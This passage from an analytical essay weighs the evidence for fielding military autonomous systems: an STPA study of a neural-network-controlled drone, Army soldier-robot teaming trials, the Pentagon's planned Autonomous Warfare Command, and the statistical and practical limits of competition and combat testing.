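Most of the guidebook describes what testers should do. For task-based certification, it lists only a 2014 paper on writing requirements for information systems as further reading, and its tools for comparing machine and human performance are still in development. It does report one result from a real test programme, a 2023 case study of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network.

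Before the aircraft's flight test, experts applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis. They drew a diagram of who or what controlled each part of the system. For each command, they asked whether danger could result from giving it, leaving it out, giving it at the wrong time or applying it for the wrong length of time. The aircraft had already gone through the compulsory airworthiness and safety reviews, but the experts found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures.

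Some of these issues concerned the handover between the software and the human. The procedures were ambiguous in places, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might have been unsafe. This matters for runtime assurance, which also has to take control from the autonomous software at a difficult moment. The study is good evidence that the compulsory reviews had missed issues, but it doesn't show how many accidents the changes prevented.

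Military Times describes an Army Research Laboratory study, dated 30 September 2026, that tested how soldiers work with several machines at once. In a two-week simulation, 13 soldiers operated a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, a next-generation rotorcraft and a shared set of small drones launched during the mission. People controlled the opposing force. The soldiers adapted quickly and coordinated well, and the workload they reported stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

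An opposing force controlled by people is a demanding test because it can change tactics when it sees a weakness. But the 13 soldiers operated a single formation, so the result depends a lot on how well these particular people worked together. Two weeks of practice may also have offset the harder missions, keeping the reported workload stable. The study is evidence that one trained group could handle this mix of machines in this simulation, but, as Military Times points out, it doesn't show that a whole brigade could do so in the field.

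Simulated machines may also affect people differently from real ones. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, AbuHijleh (2026) notes that earlier studies of one person with one robot often found that people perceived virtual and physical interactions differently, and compares trust, workload and strategy in virtual and physical teams. A soldier might send a simulated vehicle through a minefield much more readily than a real one. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*, the Army Research Laboratory uses simulation to study how robots respond to terrain, sensor inputs and threats before live tests, which makes sense as long as the live tests follow.

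Soldiers have also tried out real equipment in Project Sandhills 2.0, an exercise at Fort Bragg where they flew small drones to help clear obstacles, alongside autonomous trucks and robots for breaching barriers. Military Times reports that soldiers and companies collected feedback for future equipment but gives no success rates, so the exercise cannot support claims about what the equipment can do. Evidence about autonomy from the war in Ukraine is also limited, because most of the ground robots there are remotely operated or only partly autonomous.

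### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In autumn 2026, the Pentagon began planning to field autonomous systems much faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September and set up a team called Project Agincourt to create it. According to MeriTalk, the team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter on 19 October that the military would use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. They promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The letter gave no start date for operational testing.

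*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that requires the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Project Agincourt must send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on robotics careers by 4 December, consult Congress by the end of the year, and nominate a commander by 7 January. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing.

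The Army has its own programme. Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, as saying that if a Coco robot can deliver goods from one place to another, "surely your Army can figure this out". Coco's robots carry takeaway meals along city pavements. They are evidence that a small vehicle can find its way through a mapped city, but not that it can do so under fire or while its signals are being jammed.

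Tying money to demonstrated performance is better than relying on manufacturers' promises, but a competition can still mislead its funders. Suppose 20 drones compete in ten trials each, and all have a true success rate of 70 per cent. There is a 96 per cent chance that at least one will succeed nine or ten times. The winner would then look excellent despite being no better than the rest. The organizers can correct for this by giving the winner new trials and counting only those.

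Tests should also cover different conditions. A drone's success in a desert with GPS is weak evidence that it will work on a coast where signals are jammed. West and Strasiser want regional commanders to choose their own mix of systems, because operations in the Pacific differ from those in Europe. This could match machines to conditions better than buying the same systems for everyone, but it would also create more combinations to test with the same people and test ranges.

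Combat is the most realistic test but often the hardest to learn from. When a drone crashes behind enemy lines, its records may be lost, so the surviving records can make the system look more reliable than it is. Commanders may also use a drone they distrust only for easy missions, where it will do well.

### Fielding sooner or testing more

There are serious arguments for testing quickly. If testers spend two years preparing an aircraft for one kind of jamming, the enemy may have switched to another by the time they finish. Meanwhile, soldiers go without useful equipment and may have to do dangerous jobs themselves. The Department of Defense lists added cost and delay among the risks of outdated or overly burdensome testing. Military Times cites two retired Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, who want brigades to train with large numbers of autonomous systems before the technology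 is perfect, so that they find the failures at their home bases.

Military doctrine also creates pressure for more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Without that involvement, a fault that a person would now catch could lead directly to an attack.

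How much testing a system needs before fielding depends on the harm a failure could do. If the surveillance aircraft gets lost above cloud, the Army loses an aircraft and some photographs. Sending it early with a 10-minute limit and a good monitor is reasonable, since each flight adds evidence. A weapon that mistakes a school bus for a military truck could kill children who had no say in the decision to use it. Soldiers can practise with such a weapon early on a closed range, but pressure to field it quickly does not justify running the first tests of a new operating state where civilians live.
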